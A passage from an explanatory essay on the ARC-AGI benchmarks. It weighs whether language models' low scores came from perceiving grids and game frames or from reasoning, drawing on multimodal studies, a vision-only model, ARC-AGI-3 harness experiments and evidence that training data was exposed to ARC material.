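Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon also score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so earlier models did not fail because of a permanent limit of language models.

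*ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newest base models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. ARC Prize takes this as confirmation that more training data and larger models do not by themselves produce fluid intelligence, and that models need to adapt while they work on a task. The gap between base models and reasoning models is evidence against the hope that general training alone would fix the problem, whether it was perception or reasoning. But like o3's result, the gap does not show which of the two was the problem, because a base model also has to read the whole grid correctly without writing anything down.

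### Gemini 3 and the colour code

By late 2025 at least one leading model had learned ARC's format well. People see ARC's digits as colours, which are assigned arbitrarily. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Both colours were right. Picking two different colours at random from ARC's ten would match both digits correctly about once in 90 tries.

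Chollet and colleagues infer that the model's training included a good deal of ARC data. Such training could help even if the private test tasks never leaked. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model generate new puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times would cover the space of possible tasks so densely that the model would have little left to work out on a test task. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but they cannot tell whether it was deliberate or how much it raised the scores. A single line of reasoning from one model is good evidence of exposure, but it cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect.

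This exposure weakens the inference from high scores to fluid intelligence, because the tasks may no longer be new to the models in Chollet's sense. It also weakens the argument that scores rose while the format stayed the same. The strings of digits did not change, but the notation may have been unfamiliar to GPT-4o, whereas Gemini 3 had learned it well enough to supply the colours.

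## What happened when models were given pictures and interactive games

Patel had asked Chollet why natively multimodal models would not do much better at ARC as soon as they appeared. GPT-4o, an early model of this kind, scored 5%. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because GPT-4o could barely read the pictures.

### Images alone did worse than text

In *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the same 100 ARC tasks in several formats. It solved 19 from text, 16 from text and images together, 1 from images alone, and none when it also had to draw its answer. It also failed to transcribe any of a sample of grids shown as images, so it had little chance of finding a rule without the text. Adding images to the text clearly didn't help, though the difference between 19 and 16 is too small to show that it did harm.

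In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) tested finding the rule separately from applying it. A model first received the demonstrations as text or as images and put the rule into words. It then applied that rule to the test grid, given as text. In a further run, it applied the rule it had found from images with all the grids shown as images. The table gives the percentage of ARC-AGI-1 tasks solved.

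| Model | Rule found from text, applied in text | Rule found from images, applied in text | Rule found from images, applied to images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 13.5% | 6.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25% | 38.75% | 23.75% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

Pictures helped all three models find rules, but only by 3 to 3.5 points. They also made applying the rules much harder, because the models confused neighbouring cells when they had to work out exact positions. Serialization therefore kept the models from finding some rules that they could find in a picture. If it had been the main obstacle, the scores in the middle column should be far higher than those in the first. A clear view of the grid might help more than these pictures did, because the models saw them imperfectly.

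Zhang and colleagues then had models find the rule from images, apply it in text, and check an image of their answer against the demonstrations. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by up to 7.25 points over text alone, and o4-mini's by up to 4.5.

Text and images seem to preserve different information about a grid. In *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) compared nine text and image formats. Structured text gave precise coordinates for sparse features, while images preserved two-dimensional shapes but were sensitive to resolution. An image encoder cuts a picture into fixed patches, and a patch boundary can fall in the middle of a cell. Supplying both text and images improved the perception score by about 8 points.

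Later systems also mix text with images. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that generates candidate answers separately through text, images and code, and reports strong results on ARC-AGI-2. Because of the cost, nobody ran it with one of the three removed, so it is hard to say how much the mixture contributes.

### Right rules and wrong grids on ConceptARC

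ConceptARC is a set of 480 ARC-like tasks, each built around one simple concept, such as "inside and outside". Some researchers had argued that only multimodal models can fairly be compared with people on such tasks. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) therefore tested GPT-4V, which accepts images, and still found a large gap between people and models.

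Melanie Mitchell's group returned to the question in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which tested three reasoning models on the tasks as text and as images. Without tools, and at medium reasoning effort, o3 solved 77.1% of the tasks from text and 5.6% from images. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 66.0% to 4.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 60.2% to 5.2%. People, who saw pictures, solved 73%.

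The rules were the same in both formats, so an inability to reason cannot explain these drops. With images, the models often got even the grid size wrong. When the models could run Python, o3's score on images rose to 29.2%, and Beger and colleagues found that the models often used computer-vision software to help read the images.

Each model also had to state its rule, and the researchers judged whether the rule captured the concept the task's designers intended. The table covers runs in which the models could use Python.

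| Model | Text: correct grids | Text: share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, Gemini four times as often. A score based only on finished grids therefore understated what the models had worked out. But even o3 missed the intended rule in 60% of the tasks.

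With text, by contrast, the scores overstated how often models found the intended rule. One task requires the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the digits that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations, but the digits are arbitrary labels that someone looking at colours would not see. People gave an unintended or wrong rule for only about 7% of their correct grids, although about a fifth of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Beger and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if given the digits.

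The text format can thus help a model reach a correct answer as well as hinder it. By 2025, text also worked much better than images for these models, which counts against the simplest version of the objection. But the models were multimodal, so training on images may have improved their spatial reasoning even when they worked from text. That possibility is close to what Patel had in mind, and none of these experiments tests it.

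### A small vision network trained only on ARC

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, a paper by Hu, Cy and colleagues presented at the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, describes a model that uses no language. The model, Vision ARC, treats each task as turning one picture into another. It has 18 million parameters, against hundreds of billions in a large language model. Hu and colleagues trained it only on ARC data, using the 400 public training tasks and about 1,000 extra examples of each, and then used test-time training on each new task. It scored 54.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. An ensemble of two kinds of vision network reached 60.4%, roughly the level of the average person.

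Much of the score came from treating the grids as pictures. A version with no special visual features scored 26.8%. Hu and colleagues doubled that by giving the model two-dimensional positions, letting it process small patches instead of single cells, and training it on grids that they had moved around and enlarged. Enlargement alone added 6.2 points, which fits o1-mini's trouble with puzzles whose cells Bober-Irizar had doubled in size.

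Vision ARC shows that a system can solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks with no language and very little general knowledge if it is built to handle spatial structure and trained on similar puzzles. It cannot show why GPT-4o failed, because GPT-4o had neither the ARC training nor the test-time training. Test-time training had greatly improved LongT5, which received the grids as digits. Vision ARC's advantage also shrank on harder rules, with the ensemble scoring only 11.1% on ARC-AGI-2.

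When Hu and colleagues replaced the two-dimensional positions in the finished Vision ARC model with places along a line, its score fell only from 54.5% to 51.0%. Flattening a grid could lower a language model's score considerably more. Vision ARC puts every grid on a canvas of fixed width, so "directly below" is always the same distance along the line, whereas in a language model's input that distance varies.

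### ARC-AGI-3 and the argument that perception was not limiting

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. Each frame is a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours, which the model receives as text. A frame has 4,096 cells, compared with at most 900 in the older grids, and a new frame arrives after every move.

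The score for each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the model's number, squared. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model earns 1% for that level. At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

The perception objection applies to these games at least as well as to the older puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* rejects it by comparing two games. On a variant of TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness built at Duke University. (A harness is the software around a model that controls its input, memory and tools.) On BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that neither perception of the frames nor their format was holding models back, since the right strategy made a game solvable from the same input.

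The 97.1% score shows that the text contained everything needed to play TR87. But the Duke harness also let Opus run Python over its record of the game. A short program can list every cell of one colour or find exactly what changed between two frames, so Opus no longer had to do this by reading. The harness may therefore have helped with perception as well as memory and planning, and these effects cannot be separated in this comparison.

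BP35 is better evidence for ARC Prize's view, because the same tools should have helped there too if misreading had been the only problem. But BP35 may be harder to read even with tools. The independent researcher Harsidak Singh Banwait ran an object-finding program on the opening frames of both games and found 792 pairs of aligned objects in BP35 and 60 in TR87.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays, including what the models wrote while they played. The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target pattern. That failure is hard to blame on perception, since Opus had identified both effects correctly. The models also mistook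 games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, which could involve misreading the screen as well as poor reasoning.

### Digits against a picture in one game

Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, argues that perception is the main obstacle in ARC-AGI-3. On 12 October 2026 Banwait ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of a maze-like game, LS20, and changed only the form of the input:

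- From raw digits, it used 200 to 300 actions, kept running into walls and never finished.
- From a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 actions.
- From a picture with a written description of the layout, it took 12.
- When it could also write Python, it took 6.

The human baseline is about 10 actions. Under ARC-AGI-3's scoring, a player who took 24 would score 17% on the level, and one who took 200 would score 0.25%. If the result is typical, poor perception could reduce a fair score to nearly zero.

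However, Banwait ran only one trial, on one level of one public game, and reports ranges for it without explaining them. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but the trial needs to be repeated on many games. In a second test, on a harder level, the model failed from screenshots alone but succeeded in 6 actions after Banwait told it what the objects did and how the game worked. Because the model was given the rules, this test is weak evidence about perception.

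Banwait's complete runs don't settle the matter either. In these runs, a smaller open model that could write Python played all 25 public games. It cleared 143 of 183 levels and scored 59.4% without the software that described each frame, and cleared 138 and scored 63.5% with it. Banwait acknowledges that the runs differed in other ways and do not measure an effect of perception. Banwait also attributes 72% of the points lost in the first run to "perceptual misinduction", but this category includes false beliefs about a game's rules, which are induction errors if the model has read the frame correctly.

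Other developers have given models more than one format. ARC Prize reports that the winner of the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize lets its model choose between a picture, the raw text and a tool for zooming in on regions. Strands Agents, a project that makes software for building AI agents, says that its harness enabled Claude Opus 5 to solve every level from text alone. Opus 5 could search its records and write scripts, so this again shows that text was sufficient for a strong model with programs to help read it.

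### Lost memory

OpenAI found another reason for the low scores. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has at least 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 frames.

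OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. By OpenAI's estimate, the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in making its model look good, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests.

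ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on non-public games. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
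| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gain was large even with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so keeping a better record of the game probably helped too.

Both of OpenAI's set-ups gave the model the frames as text. ARC Prize says its two harnesses differ only in how they manage the model's context, and Astra's notes refer to colours by number, so Astra almost certainly received text in both as well. A change of format therefore cannot explain either model's gain. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so the 64-by-64 grid of digits was not a serious obstacle for it, even if it had been one for earlier models.

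Lost memory could also explain what the replays show. A model that discovers what a key does at step 4 and then loses its reasoning may well fail to use the discovery later, even if it saw and reasoned well at the time. But memory and perception are hard to separate completely, because a model that remembers which object is the player and where the walls are doesn't need to find them again in 4,096 digits on every turn.

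By November 2026 the leading models had nearly perfect scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, but doesn't say which harness each score came from. Some other models still score close to zero. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. It can evidently read ordinary grids of digits, so the notation alone is unlikely to be why it fails. But the game frames are more than four times as large as the biggest of those grids, and the model has to keep track of many frames while it works out what the game is.
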